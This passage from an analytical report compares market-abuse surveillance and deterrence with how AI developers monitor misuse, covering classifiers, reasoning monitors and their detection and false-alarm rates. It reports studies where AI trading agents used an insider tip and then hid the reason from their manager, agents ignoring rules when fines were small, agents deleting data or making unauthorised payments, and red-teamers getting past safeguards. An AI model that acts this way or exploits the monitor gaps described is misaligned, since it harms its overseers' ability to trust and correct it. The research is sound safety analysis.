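The lower half of the table covers the possibility that the 1.1 percent estimate could be much too high. If it is ten times too high, there is less manipulation to find, but the analysts have almost as many alerts to read, and nearly all of them are false alarms.

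In the first row, the exchange gets about 119 alerts per trading day. If an initial check takes half an hour, eight people would need a full day to check the alerts for one offence on one exchange. The exchange could raise the threshold until the software flags only 1 percent of clean prices, but the detection rate would then fall below 90 percent. Quiet violations would be missed first because they are closest to the threshold.

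Human review involves the same trade-off. If analysts pass on 80 percent of the correct alerts and 10 percent of the false alarms, investigators receive 7,920 real violations and 4,945 false alarms. That is a much better mix than the analysts had, but the review has lost another 1,980 violations.

### Why alerts seldom become cases

An analyst who opens one of these alerts may see that someone bought heavily just before the close. The buyer could be a manipulator, a trader reacting to late news, or a fund manager who has to invest clients' money that day at something near the official price. The difference is intent, and according to Comerton-Forde and Putniņš, proving it often takes recorded phone calls or intercepted emails in which the manipulator states the purpose. Surveillance of trading can't supply that evidence, which helps explain why regulators sometimes settle for a warning.

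Insider trading cases can depend on the same kind of evidence. In FINRA's account, Sean Stewart, a managing director at J.P. Morgan, told his father about a coming deal. When FINRA asked the bank about the father's trading, Stewart claimed that his father had made the decision independently. He then passed on three more deals, but he had learned from the inquiry to hide better, and a friend of his father's now placed the trades. The inquiry had also prompted investigations by the SEC and the FBI, and the friend agreed to wear a wire. He recorded the father saying that Stewart had been angry at him for not using a tip handed to him "on a silver platter." Stewart went to prison. Without the recording, prosecutors would have had a much harder time disproving his story.

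An AI company can avoid part of this loss because it can block a request without proving intent, though it still has to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones that use the same words.

Investigations like Stewart's take a lot of work. In 2024 FINRA had about 65 people working on insider trading and front running (trading ahead of a client's order). An investigation took around six to eight months and produced a 10- to 30-page document for the SEC or another authority. Comerton-Forde and Putniņš estimate that raising the budget per stock by 1 percent raises the prosecution rate by 1.5 percent. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Plan Lowers SEC Exam Funding, Pitches CFTC Fee Offsets* (2026) shows SEC enforcement spending falling from $694 million in 2025 to an estimated $607 million in 2026.

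Banks and fund managers, which monitor their own trading, are short of reviewers too. Their software can raise an alert the second a trade goes through, but often nobody is free to read it. Justin Nathan, head of surveillance at DimeTrades, says in A-Team Insight's *Real-Time Surveillance is Still a Misnomer, but AI is Shortening the Window* that many firms would be glad to review alerts within ten days. The workload is also hard to predict. Jason Shiu, who manages surveillance compliance at Vanguard, expected US tariff announcements to cause a surge in bond alerts one April, but the surge came a month later because of events outside the United States. AI models can now summarize in moments market data that used to take analysts hours, but at the larger firms the main benefit so far has been faster work rather than fewer false alarms.

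A trader can also spread a scheme over several markets. One who owns options on a stock might buy shares at the close, lose a little on them, and make far more on the options because the share price rose. A surveillance system that covers only shares would show a small, unprofitable purchase, and one that covers only options would show an ordinary position. Andrew Adams, who runs trade surveillance for Europe and Asia at the Royal Bank of Canada, says in *Trading desks urged to bolster cross-market surveillance* that firms built most of their systems "instrument-by-instrument, desk-by-desk, venue by venue." FINRA's coverage is much broader, since it monitors trading for 35 US stock and options exchanges.

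Even a complete record is little help to investigators who are looking at the wrong company. Matthew Panuwat, an executive at a company that was about to be taken over, bought options in a similar company rather than in his own. He expected the takeover news to raise the similar company's value, and he made more than $100,000. The SEC took him to court, but a search limited to trades in the takeover target would have missed him.

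### From referral to court

Official referral figures count the suspicions that remain after analysts dismiss the alerts they consider harmless. FINRA referred 1,729 cases of possible fraud, insider trading or other misconduct to the SEC, other regulators or law enforcement in 2025, according to its *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026). FINRA's *Key Statistics* lists 1,781 market abuse referrals for 2020. Referrals were therefore no higher in 2025 than in 2020, although the number of market events FINRA processed nearly tripled over that period, from 315 billion to 885 billion a day. More events don't necessarily mean more crime, since a computer that keeps revising its quotes adds events without breaking any law.

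More than 450 of FINRA's referrals in 2023 concerned insider trading. The SEC brought 34 insider trading cases in its 2024 fiscal year, which began in October 2023, and 31 the year after, according to Cooley's *SEC Announces FY2025 Enforcement Results Emphasizing Focus on Fraud* (2026). That is about 13 referrals for every case in fiscal 2024. The true success rate could be higher, because several referrals may concern the same group of traders and criminal prosecutors or foreign regulators handle some of them, or lower, because some SEC cases start from a tip instead of a referral.

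The SEC has begun to publish how many investigations it closes without action. In fiscal 2025 it closed 1,095 matters of all kinds this way and filed 456 enforcement actions, according to its statement in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). It received a record 53,753 tips, complaints and referrals that year. WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) shows that the number of actions has since fallen to 348 in fiscal 2026, from 583 two years earlier. Insider trading may be an exception, since Brattle's *Q3 Numbers Refine Picture of SEC Enforcement Trajectory* (2026) found that these cases surged in the third quarter of that year. The SEC (2026) maintains that the number of actions isn't the most informative measure of its work. It is also a poor measure of crime, because it can fall by 40 percent in two years when the regulator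 changes its priorities.

In the UK, trading firms and exchanges report suspicious trades and orders to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). It received 3,806 reports in 2025, according to its *Number STORs received 2025*. Of these, 3,124 concerned insider dealing (insider trading) and 679 concerned manipulation. Staff assess every report and either close it or open a preliminary review. In 2024, reports took an average of 80 days from receipt to the end of this stage, according to the FCA's *Information on number suspicious transaction and order reports (STORs) received by UKFIU* (2025).

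Few of the reports seem to lead to a penalty. Ashurst found that the FCA had 37 open insider dealing cases on 31 July 2025. In the year to March 2026 the FCA fined 12 people for market abuse, about one for every 300 reports it receives in a year. Two others went to prison for insider dealing and money laundering. The fines mostly relate to reports from earlier years, so this ratio is as rough as the American one.

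Cases are slow in both countries. FCA investigations that closed in 2023/24 took an average of 42 months, though HSF Kramer's *FCA enforcement an end of term report* (2025) notes that five recent ones reached a public outcome in under 16 months. In the United States, Steven Gallagher began recommending stocks to his Twitter followers in December 2019 while secretly selling his own holdings. For two of the stocks, he also placed orders at the end of the day to push up the closing price. The SEC charged him in 2021, and a jury found him liable in September 2025. The jury could compare his public recommendations with his trades, which is much more evidence than most closing price alerts provide. Even so, the verdict came almost six years after the scheme began.

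### Old tests on a new product

When a product is new, surveillance teams also have to learn what normal trading looks like. In August 2026, DeNault and Taylor explained why the usual tests for insider trading give misleading results in prediction markets.

One way to detect insider trading is to look for trades made just before an announcement. This suits the stock market, where someone who knows that a company will report good earnings still doesn't know what its share price will be, because the chief executive might resign or interest rates might rise first. Buying just before the announcement reduces that risk. In a prediction market, the same person can buy a contract on the earnings figure itself. Other events can't affect that bet, and waiting gives the information time to leak, so DeNault and Taylor expect a rational insider to buy at once, perhaps weeks ahead. The timing test still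 works where inside information only comes into existence at the last moment, as with an election result or an interest rate decision.

The argument is based on reasoning about what a clever insider would do, without trading data. The six Polymarket wallets that bet on a strike against Iran did so shortly beforehand. But if the argument is right, Mitts and Ofir's Polymarket screen has a blind spot for early bets, because it treated a bet as more suspicious the closer it came to the event.

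Tests based on price moves have a different problem. A 40 percent jump in a large company's share price is important, but a prediction market contract that goes from 5 to 7 cents has also risen 40 percent, and that may mean very little. A contract at 80 cents can't rise 40 percent, because it never pays more than a dollar. Setting the threshold in cents doesn't solve this. If it is 10 cents, a move from 2 to 8 cents raises no alert, although it quadruples the value of the position. DeNault and Taylor suggest measuring how much a trader gained from the trades instead.

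The win-rate test can miss guilty traders as well as flag innocent ones. In stocks, people commonly assume that a trader without inside information will make money on fewer than 70 percent of trades. Suppose two people each bet on ten unrelated events. The first buys contracts at 95 cents and wins nine times, slightly below the 9.5 wins the prices implied. The second buys contracts at 10 cents and wins five times. If the prices were fair, the second trader would win at least five times by luck only about once in 600 tries. Yet a 70 percent threshold flags the first trader and misses the second. To avoid this, surveillance staff have to compare each trader's wins with the odds implied by the contract prices.

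AI developers can have the same problem when they reuse a monitor. Hundreds of requests in a minute might be a sign that someone is abusing a chatbot but be normal for an agent working through a long task.

DeNault works for Kalshi, which has an interest in seeing insider trading addressed through better surveillance rather than stricter rules on which contracts it may list. That makes his and Taylor's criticism of the standard tests more credible than their confidence in the replacements, for which they give no results. They mainly propose examining unusually profitable positions after a market has settled. By then investigators know who won and how much, which should make insiders easier to find, but the people who bet against them have already lost their money.

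## How punishment makes up for missed cases in markets, and whether it can for AI

Catching an insider trader may deter others, even if it happens too late to help the victims. This deterrent effect is the best argument for surveillance that catches only a small share of offenders. Similarly, ticket inspectors who check one train in twenty recover few unpaid fares, but most passengers still buy a ticket.

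The economist Gary Becker gave the idea its standard form in 1968. Suppose a violation brings a gain G and the authorities catch it with probability p. A violator they catch loses the gain and pays a penalty F on top. For someone who cares only about the average result, the violation pays only if

(1 − p)G > pF

The left side is the gain times the chance of keeping it, and the right side is the penalty times the chance of paying it. The two are equal when F = G × (1 − p)/p, so that is the smallest penalty that removes the incentive. For the catch rates estimated earlier, it comes to:

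| Violation | Catch rate | Penalty needed, as a multiple of the gain | Penalty needed for a gain of $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider trading before takeovers, higher estimate | 28% | 2.6 | $260,000 |
| Insider trading before takeovers, lower estimate | 14% | 6.1 | $610,000 |
| Insider trading before earnings news, from the raw counts | 1% | 99 | $9.9 million |
| Closing price manipulation | 0.3% | 332 | $33 million |

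Actual fines are much smaller. *Legal Risk and Insider Trading* (Kacperczyk and Pagnotta, 2024) uses data from 530 SEC investigations. The average trader made $1.27 million and paid $1.67 million in financial penalties, and the medians were about $95,000 and $160,000. Fines of 1.3 to 1.7 times the gain would be enough on their own only if the authorities caught about 40 percent of violations. An earlier version, *Becker Meets Kyle* (Kacperczyk and Pagnotta, 2019), used data up to 2015 and put the penalties at around four times the profits, which is still less than six times.

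The rest of the deterrent has to come from prison and from the loss of a career and reputation. Slightly more than 10 percent of the traders in the earlier version were sentenced to prison. At a catch rate of 14 percent, someone with the median gain would have to risk losing at least $420,000 in these ways to be deterred. A mid-career banker or lawyer could easily lose that much. For closing price manipulation, it is hard to think of any personal loss large enough to make up a multiple of 332.

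However, the catch rate covers only people who broke the law. Suppose 100 people learn of a coming takeover. Sixty of them work on the deal and don't trade because they would face a 50 percent chance of prosecution. The other 40 heard about it from a friend, face a 14 percent chance, and trade. The authorities catch only five or six of the 40, even though the fear of prosecution prevented 60 violations. Patel and Putniņš make the related argument that the catch rate for insider trading has to be low, because no rational person would do it if the rate were high. A low catch rate is therefore compatible with strong deterrence or with none. To tell which, researchers have to look at how people respond when the risk of prosecution changes.

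### When the risk of punishment changes

Kacperczyk and Pagnotta studied two such changes. In 2014, a federal appeals court's ruling in *United States v. Newman* narrowed the law on insider trading. The ruling mainly affected people trading on someone else's tip, so those who had the information first-hand could serve as a comparison. The tipped traders became bolder, and the dollar volume of their trades rose by 0.31 standard deviations.

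The other change was the tenure of the New York prosecutor Preet Bharara, who was known for pursuing insider traders. Insiders in his district traded less aggressively while he was in office. A normalized measure of their share of trading fell by 67 percent. The tips they acted on also became more valuable, by 0.20 standard deviations. This suggests that they had begun to pass up weaker tips, and it is the closest the study comes to observing violations that didn't happen.

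This is fairly good causal evidence, since neither change was obviously a response to these traders' behavior. But the data cover only offenders whom the SEC later prosecuted, so they leave out anyone who was deterred completely. Kacperczyk and Pagnotta argue that this makes their estimates too low, because people who ignore legal risks trade conspicuously and are overrepresented among those prosecuted. As a check, they looked at cases that began with a report of unusual trading, which should involve the least careful traders, and found that even those traders had responded to both changes.

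Some of the deterrence reported in the study can also be read as concealment. In the study's model, an insider who fears prosecution makes smaller trades and spreads them out, partly because the regulator looks for unusual volume. Smaller trades do less damage, but they are also harder to find, which would lower the catch rate.

The evidence on whistleblowers is weaker. Since 2010 the SEC has paid people who report violations and protected them from retaliation. By 2016 it had received more than 14,000 tips, about 1,000 of them on insider trading. Patel and Putniņš estimate that the programme multiplied the chance of detecting insider trading that took place before earnings announcements by 2.7 to 3.0. Over the same period, the estimated share of earnings announcements preceded by insider trading fell from over 10 percent to under 5 percent. The estimated share for takeovers fell less, from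 27 percent in 2010 to 21 percent in 2016.

These estimates compare the years before 2010 with the years after, without a comparison group of stocks that the programme left out. Markets were also recovering from a financial crisis, Bharara had just taken office, and the Dodd-Frank Act brought in heavier penalties, so the model can't easily separate the programme's effects from the effects of these changes. It also can't easily distinguish more detection from less crime, since the programme is supposed to affect both. The tripling is plausible because a colleague knows things that no trading record shows, but it is not a measured effect of the programme.

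Budgets are the third piece of evidence. Comerton-Forde and Putniņš estimate that a 1 percent larger budget per stock goes with 2 percent less closing price manipulation, in addition to the 1.5 percent rise in the prosecution rate mentioned earlier. Taken at face value, this means a 10 percent larger budget would go with about 17 percent less manipulation.

This estimate may overstate what a larger budget achieves. The same 10 percent increase would raise the catch rate from 0.30 to about 0.35 percent, or one more prosecution for every 2,000 or so manipulated closing prices. A manipulator who follows Becker's formula would hardly react to that. Perhaps manipulators react to the regulator's visible activity rather than to the true odds, which they can't know either. Or perhaps something other than the budget explains the effect. The estimate relies mainly on changes over time in two countries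 where budgets grew steadily for a decade, so anything else that improved over that decade could look like an effect of money. The data come from eight legal cases, which are too few to give much confidence either way.

The best evidence shows that fear of prosecution changes how insiders trade, but the estimates of how much crime it prevents could be quite inaccurate. In each case, the person deciding whether to break the law has something to lose.

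### Users, who may have little to lose

An AI company's usual penalty is a ban, which often costs the user no more than the price of a new account. Suppose a fraudster expects to make $100 from one good answer, the monitor catches 80 percent of such requests before the answer goes out, and each catch costs the fraudster a $20 account. On average, the fraudster loses four accounts, worth $80, before a request gets through. That leaves a $20 profit, even though the monitor's catch rate is nearly six times the rate for insider trading. If new accounts are free, F is practically zero and the attempt is profitable at any catch rate below 100 percent.

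The company can raise F by checking identities, so that a ban applies to the person and not just the account, or by reporting serious cases to the police. These measures should work on an employee who uses the service under her own name, but much less well on someone in a country where the police aren't interested. With an open-weight model, there is no account to ban, and the police have to discover the crime in some other way.

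Deterrence also depends on someone intending the violation. The man whose AI assistant cancelled a stranger's gym booking had only asked it to move him up the waiting list. The threat of a ban would have prevented the cancellation only if it had scared him off using the assistant at all.

### Companies, which can fix the product

A company is a better target for punishment because it has assets, can't easily come back under another name, and controls the design. In Becker's formula, its gain is what it saves by releasing a product with a known weakness, and a large enough expected fine or damages award makes it cheaper to fix the weakness than to leave it. Here p is the chance that someone discovers the harm, traces it to the product and wins in court. The penalty F can't exceed what the company can pay, so the threat fails for harms larger than the company is worth. A company may also choose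 to monitor less closely if it expects its own records to be used against it.

Companies face a real but vague legal threat over insider trading by their AI systems. In *Artificial Insider*, a 2026 law review note, Manabat found no US statute or SEC rule written for the problem. In June 2025 the SEC withdrew proposed rules on conflicts of interest when brokers and investment advisers use predictive software, and it has returned to conventional insider trading cases. But FINRA requires brokers to supervise their trading, whether or not AI is involved. Under Delaware law, shareholders can sue directors who ignore known risks, though courts usually dismiss such suits early.

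Manabat wants financial firms to write their own policies on AI and insider trading, and points out that such policies can also help regulators. Matthew Panuwat, the executive who bought options in a company similar to his own, worked for a firm whose insider trading policy was broad enough to cover the trade. The court treated that policy as evidence that he had a duty not to trade. If a firm writes down what its AI agents may not do, it could likewise be easier to hold the people directing them responsible.

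### Models, which pay no fine

Human insiders face lawsuits, prison and shame. Manabat observes that none of these applies to an AI system, so their deterrent effect disappears when a firm hands a person's job to an agent.

Yet models do react when a prompt mentions penalties. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, had twelve models act as a company's purchasing assistant. A regulation required the company to buy from suppliers with an environmental certificate, but the cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one charged $2,800. When the prompt stated the requirement but didn't mention enforcement, Google's Gemini 3 Flash chose a certified supplier every time. When the prompt added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, it did so in only 34 percent of runs. When the audit was likely and the fine was $7,200, it again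 chose a certified supplier every time. Each figure comes from at most 25 runs, but the drop is too large to be noise.

The small fine lowered compliance because it replaced a rule with a low price for breaking it. Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a well-known study of daycare centres, where parents picked up their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine for lateness. But OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash obeyed the firmly worded rule whatever the fine. In some cases, news that regulators had fined another company raised compliance sharply. When the rule was loosely worded and the fine small, compliance by xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast rose from 8 to 92 percent. But under the same loosely worded rule, every model's compliance fell to 9 percent or less when the user mentioned a deadline.

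A sentence about a fine changes the model's output in the same way as other sentences in the prompt, and it would have the same effect if it were false. This is not deterrence of the model, because the fine would fall on the company and no model lost anything in any run. Okamoto and colleagues recommend leaving the amounts out of the prompt for models that treat fines as a business cost, which would be odd advice for deterring a person.

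Models can imitate deterrence. In *Law in Silico* (2025), human characters played by models committed less crime as the described punishment became harsher. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) tested models as players themselves, in a game where four players decide how many of their 20 tokens to put into a shared pot. The option to punish one another raises contributions among people by about twelve tokens in the last round, but contributions among AI agents fell slightly.

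A developer can correct a misbehaving model, which has one great advantage over punishment. A correction reaches every copy the developer runs, while a prison sentence affects one trader and whoever hears about it. A low catch rate is also less of a handicap when many copies make the same mistake. If the catch rate is p, then on average (1 − p)/p violations get through before the first catch, or about six at a catch rate of 14 percent and 332 at 0.3 percent. This is the same ratio as in Becker's formula, but here it is the number of times the harm happens before anyone can start on a fix. The calculation assumes that each violation has an independent chance of being caught. If a model hides a certain kind of violation in the same way every time, the monitor may miss all of them.

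### AI agents that trade on inside information

In 2023 Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, ran a well-known early experiment on insider trading by an AI agent. It made OpenAI's GPT-4 the trading agent of an invented company. As Manabat recounts, a manager wrote that the company was doing badly, the agent looked for safer trades and found none, and a colleague predicted that the market would fall. Then an employee told the agent about an unannounced merger and warned that trading on the news wasn't allowed. In some runs GPT-4 bought the stock anyway and misled its manager about the reason. It usually wrote in its reasoning that the trade was wrong or illegal.

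GPT-4 is long out of date, but newer models still do this. In *When Agents Collude*, Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the scenario on seven open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and DeepSeek families. The models' instructions ranged from ethical to ruthless, but none told them to use the tip or hide it. The models worked either alone or in teams of three, in which one agent gathered information, one recommended a strategy and one decided. Single agents traded on the tip in 35 percent of runs, and teams did so in 68 percent. About nine in ten of those that traded then concealed the reason in their report, and nearly all of these continued to conceal it when the manager asked directly.

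Those seven models are well behind the best of 2026. The closest evidence on stronger models comes from *AgentDecept* (2026), a general test of deception by agents under pressure. Among runs with a clear verdict, it found no deception by Claude Opus 5, little by GPT-6 Astra, and the highest rate in Gemini 3.1 Pro. These results are encouraging for some frontier models, but they don't show how those models would handle a merger tip.

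*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) gives some reasons to doubt that these agents weigh gains against losses and would respond to a better-designed penalty. In a version of the trading scenario with Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, the models leaned more towards hiding the tip when the manager didn't already know about it, by 33 and 13 percentage points respectively. This suggests that the chance to mislead someone mattered, although the effect nearly vanished when the question was worded negatively. But telling the agent to maximise returns made it more inclined to conceal the tip even when concealment would forfeit the gains, whereas an agent weighing gains against losses should have become less inclined to. Shkolnikov treats this last result as exploratory because checks on whether the models had registered the payoffs fell short.

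Correction has worked better. Onyame and colleagues trained the models on general examples of honesty, none of which involved insider trading, and the share of runs in which a team traded on the tip fell from 68 to 37 percent. In a second stage, a smaller model already trained for honesty guided the larger one word by word. The share of runs in which a team traded, lied and kept lying fell from 62 percent originally to 30 percent after the first stage and 15 percent after the second. The models' scores on standard tests fell by at most about three percentage points. Manabat writes that AI systems lack the moral counterweights that restrain people, and this training seems to supply a partial substitute. But 15 percent is still high for a trading desk, and under the harshest pressure the figure was 28 percent.

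Manabat knew of no real case of insider trading by a misaligned AI system, but such a case could have gone undetected. The experimenters knew which stock to watch because they had planted the tip, whereas a firm's compliance staff would not know. Manabat therefore recommends that a person approve every action an agent selects, for instance by keeping the agent off live trading platforms. That person would still have to recognise a trade based on a tip, which human analysts already find difficult. Manabat also suggests giving separate AI licences to teams that must not share information, so that what the merger team knows is less likely to reach the agent that picks stocks.

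## What monitors of AI systems catch

A developer can correct a model or ban a user only after noticing that the model did something wrong or that the user misused it. AI companies look for both problems using classifiers that check requests and answers, models that read an agent's actions and reasoning, and reviews of whole accounts.

### Classifiers that can block an answer

A classifier scores how likely a piece of text is to be harmful, and the system blocks anything that scores above a threshold the developer picks. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers use this method to stop its models from helping anyone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The early version checked the request and the answer separately. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced it with a classifier that checks the request first and then rechecks the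 whole exchange while the model is writing. It can stop an answer partway through and recognise a harmful answer that looks harmless without the question.

These checks are fast. A small guard model needs at most about 40 milliseconds to reach a verdict on an Nvidia B300 chip, judging by a comparison in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token* (Manohararajah and Thangarasa, 2026). The paper is about a faster chip that its authors' company is designing.

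The computing needed for monitoring used to be a bigger problem. The early Constitutional Classifiers added about 23 percent to the computing needed to run the model, and checking the whole exchange with a single large classifier added half as much again. Cunningham and colleagues reduced this by having a smaller classifier check everything and pass about 10 percent of the traffic to a stronger one that needs three times as much computing. By these figures, the smaller classifier accounted for about 77 percent of the system's computing because it ran on every exchange. In the final version they replaced it with a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the guarded model computes anyway while it writes. The whole system then needed 40 times less computing than checking every exchange with the single large classifier, which works out to just under 1 percent of the computing needed to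 run the model.

OpenAI's system has a similar structure. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a fast classifier picks out conversations about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and a second model compares these with OpenAI's policy and blocks the high-risk answers. For some riskier uses, the system also pauses an answer when the model's internal activity suggests something harmful is coming, and resumes it if a separate check finds nothing wrong.

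### Monitors that read an agent's actions and reasoning

An agent can do damage without writing anything that looks harmful. OpenAI therefore added a monitor for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. The monitor looks for actions the user didn't ask for, such as deleting data or sending private files elsewhere. It reads the conversation, the agent's actions and the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

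This monitor runs alongside the agent and doesn't approve each step in advance. It can pause or end a conversation when it finds something serious, but OpenAI acknowledges that harmful actions can happen before the monitor intervenes. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also mentions a "significant compute cost" for the monitor, without giving a figure.

An agent's written reasoning, or chain of thought, matters because its actions can be ambiguous. If an agent does a poor job on safety research, its actions may look the same whether it made an honest mistake or did badly on purpose. The chain of thought sometimes contains evidence of the agent's intent.

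A monitor that reads a model's chain of thought catches misbehavior only if the reasoning mentions what the monitor is looking for. Researchers call this property monitorability. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes a model's default monitorability from its monitorability when it is trying to avoid detection.

OpenAI tested the default kind in several ways. In one test, it gave the model a hint and asked a monitor whether the hint had changed the model's answer. In another, the monitor had to tell whether the model had cheated on a coding task. Monitors that could read the reasoning did much better than those that saw only actions and final answers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found the same with Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's system card for that model. AISI's monitors did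 best when they read the raw reasoning rather than a summary. But monitors that relied on the reasoning did worse with Astra than with Sol, mostly because Astra writes less of it and sometimes none.

### Reviews of whole accounts

Some misuse can be seen only across many conversations that each look acceptable. OpenAI sends accounts that reach a risk threshold to an automated review and, in some cases, to a person. It can then restrict what the account may do, ask the user to apply to a programme for vetted researchers, or ban the account. For accounts it considers higher-risk, OpenAI also makes the model refuse more requests and gives its monitors more context.

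Account review is the slowest kind of monitoring because an account must first build up a record. It also takes staff time, and a mistake harms a user much more than one refused answer does. OpenAI calls it "a coarse tool" because defensive security work can resemble an attack. On the developer interface, a single account may belong to a company with thousands of customers. OpenAI lets such companies label requests with a code for each customer, so that OpenAI can act against one customer instead of the whole company.

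### Detection rates and false alarms

A detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless items that the monitor flags. A monitor that flags everything has a detection rate of 100 percent. Yet developers rarely publish both rates for the same test:

| System | Test set | Harmful items caught | Harmless items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 monitor, biology | Difficult cases chosen by OpenAI | 94.8% | Not given |
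| GPT-5.6 monitor, cybersecurity | Difficult cases chosen by OpenAI | 80.6% | Not given |
| GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards | SecureBio's biology requests | 82.9% | 4.7% |
| First Constitutional Classifiers | Real traffic | Unknown | At most 0.38% |
| First Constitutional Classifiers | Chemistry questions from MMLU | Not applicable | 1.5% |
| First Constitutional Classifiers | Chemistry questions from GPQA | Not applicable | 26% |
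| Constitutional Classifiers++ | Real traffic | Unknown | At most 0.05% |

OpenAI's test set for GPT-5.6 combined real conversations that were borderline or plausibly high-risk, conversations that its investigators wanted the monitor to catch, and invented conversations for kinds of misuse that OpenAI hadn't seen in practice. The threshold depends on OpenAI's policy, because the monitor has to place a conversation in a category that OpenAI counts as high-risk.

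The Astra result comes from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and covers the model's own refusals as well as the monitors. SecureBio also counted answers without substance as refusals. GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 66.2 percent of the harmful requests but allowed 99 percent of the harmless ones. OpenAI's newer system therefore catches more harmful requests but also blocks more legitimate biology requests.

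To limit false alarms in the earlier stages of their work, Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic first set a classifier's threshold so that it would flag 0.1 percent of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and then tested how well it resisted attack. They tried the final system on real traffic without letting it block anything, and it flagged 0.05 percent of it. The false-alarm rate can't be much higher than that, and it will be lower if some of the flagged conversations were harmful.

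The two chemistry rows show that the false alarm rate depends heavily on the test set. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports false alarms on 1.5 percent of questions from MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, but on 26 percent of questions from GPQA, a graduate-level set. The average user would rarely get a wrongful refusal, but a research chemist might get several a day. Larger classifiers raised fewer false alarms.

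Detection rates are also averages, so they may not show how well a monitor works against a skilled user. After six hours of expert work, AISI found a method that got past GPT-5.5's safeguards on every harmful cybersecurity request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking the final version. With GPT-5.6, AISI found such methods in every round of testing, often within hours. Its testers could read the monitor's reasoning and exact policy, which ordinary attackers can't, and OpenAI worked to fix each reported method before release. Still, a monitor that catches 80.6 percent of a test set may catch almost nothing from someone who has found a method that works. Anthropic's final system did better in its own trials, where more than 1,700 hours of attempts produced no single method that drew detailed answers to all eight test questions.

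### One harmful conversation in 100,000

As in market surveillance, most alerts are false alarms when violations are rare, and harmful conversations may be much rarer than manipulated closing prices. Suppose that one conversation in 100,000 is harmful, and that a monitor flags 99 percent of harmful conversations and 0.1 percent of the rest. Among 10 million conversations, 100 are harmful, and the monitor flags 99 of them. It also flags about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about one alert in 100 is correct.

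Halving the false-alarm rate to 0.05 percent, the highest rate Anthropic's final system could have had on real traffic, would make about one alert in 50 correct. For half the alerts to be correct, the monitor could flag at most one in 100,000 harmless conversations.

A second check helps. If it keeps 95 percent of the correct alerts and removes 99 percent of the false ones, 94 correct alerts and 100 false alarms remain. But this assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. If one classifier mistakenly flags a student's question about nerve agents, the next one probably will too.

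Rare events also make some common performance scores misleading. For its monitorability tests, OpenAI uses a score based on the share of violations a monitor catches and the share of harmless cases it clears, and one simple version multiplies the two. Take two monitors:

- One catches 99 percent of violations and clears 90 percent of harmless cases, so it scores 0.89. With one harmful conversation in 100,000, about one of its alerts in 10,000 is right.
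- The other catches 80 percent and clears 99.9 percent, so it scores 0.80. About one of its alerts in 126 is right.

The monitor with the lower score is far more useful to a team that has to read the alerts. The score is reasonable for comparing how much two models reveal in their reasoning, but not for choosing a monitor for a service with millions of users.

### Conversations outside the monitor's reach

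These rates apply only to traffic that passes through the monitor. It does not cover copies of an open-weight model running on other people's computers. If a fifth of all harmful biology requests went to such copies, a monitor that catches 94.8 percent of the rest would catch 76 percent of the total.

Coverage can also differ within one company's products. OpenAI doesn't apply its new agent monitor to Astra in Chat Completions, one of its developer interfaces, because the model can't reason and use tools at the same time there. In Responses, a newer interface, OpenAI monitors every request, but some requests aren't linked to earlier ones. The monitor can alert the customer about these requests, but it can't reconstruct what the agent has been doing or pause it automatically. A detection rate measured in one interface may therefore not hold in another.

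The OpenAI monitors behind the 94.8 and 80.6 percent figures look for biological, chemical and cybersecurity risks, so the figures don't cover fraud or stalking. Outsiders who do their own monitoring may have less information. When AISI tested Astra through the interface that customers use, up to 80 percent of the summaries of its reasoning were missing in long simulated cyberattacks.

### Why these rates aren't catch rates

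OpenAI's detection rate of 94.8 percent is not comparable to the 14 to 28 percent of insider trading before takeovers that ends in prosecution. OpenAI counted how many violations it already knew about were flagged by its monitor, while the economists' figure also includes violations that nobody had noticed. A comparable market test would run surveillance software on the trades of convicted insiders. The software would probably do well, since such software helped to convict many of them.

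The comparable figure for AI would be a company's catch rate in real use, which nobody can calculate without knowing how many harmful conversations there are. Results from a test set could understate that rate, because developers choose difficult cases while an ordinary criminal may ask for help openly, or overstate it, because the test set contains only kinds of harm that someone has already recognised.

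*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) calls for testing reasoning monitors under the conditions in which developers would use them. Its own test uses physics problems on which the models got about a third of the final answers wrong, so mistakes were much more common than harmful conversations are on a real service. Real traffic also changes after the test. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) tests an alarm for such changes on four classifiers. The alarm detected 91.5 percent of the changes and went off in 5.6 percent of the comparison runs where nothing had changed. An alarm like this can warn a developer that an old detection rate may no longer hold, but it doesn't measure the new rate.

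The number of alerts alone can't show whether a model misbehaves less or the monitor misses more. To compare Astra with Sol, OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its staff had given a coding agent, had each model redo the last step with simulated tools, and used a monitor to grade the results. The monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking, and 73 of Sol's. The grades relied on the chain of thought, and Astra's gives monitors less evidence, so part of the drop could be misbehaviour that the monitor missed. Other evidence suggests that much of the improvement is real. In simulated workplaces, Astra caused unwanted outcomes such as unauthorised payments in 3.4 percent of runs, against 18.8 percent for Sol.

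### Estimating the number of missed violations

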